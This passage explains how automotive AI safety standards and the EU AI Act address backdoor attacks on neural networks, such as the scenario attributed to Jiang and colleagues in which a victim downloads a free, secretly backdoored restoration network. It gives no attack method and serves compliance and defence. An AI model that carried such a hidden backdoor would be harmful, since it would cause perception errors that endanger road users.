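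ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers the data, development, testing and monitoring of AI components, and calls for a reasoned argument that the result is safe. It mainly addresses unsafe behaviour caused by errors and model limitations. Deliberate attacks fall more under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering. A supplier needs to connect the two because a backdoor attack looks like an ordinary perception error.

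Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering these attacks explicitly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulated training data, manipulated pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to AI in ordinary cars. Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including the rules for approving motor vehicles, from most of the Act's requirements. The European Commission must, however, take requirements such as those in Article 15 into account when it adopts new rules on AI safety components under the vehicle laws. Until it does, a carmaker's duties concerning a backdoored network come mainly from the vehicle rules, including UN Regulation No. 155.

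The Act can apply directly to other uses of restoration networks, such as in a camera system that identifies people at a distance or a safety component for managing road traffic. Article 25 requires the provider of such a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt, so this requirement would generally not help against the attack that Jiang and colleagues assume, in which the victim downloads a free network from a stranger. The provider would still have to meet Article 15, but would have no contract that entitles it to the training data.
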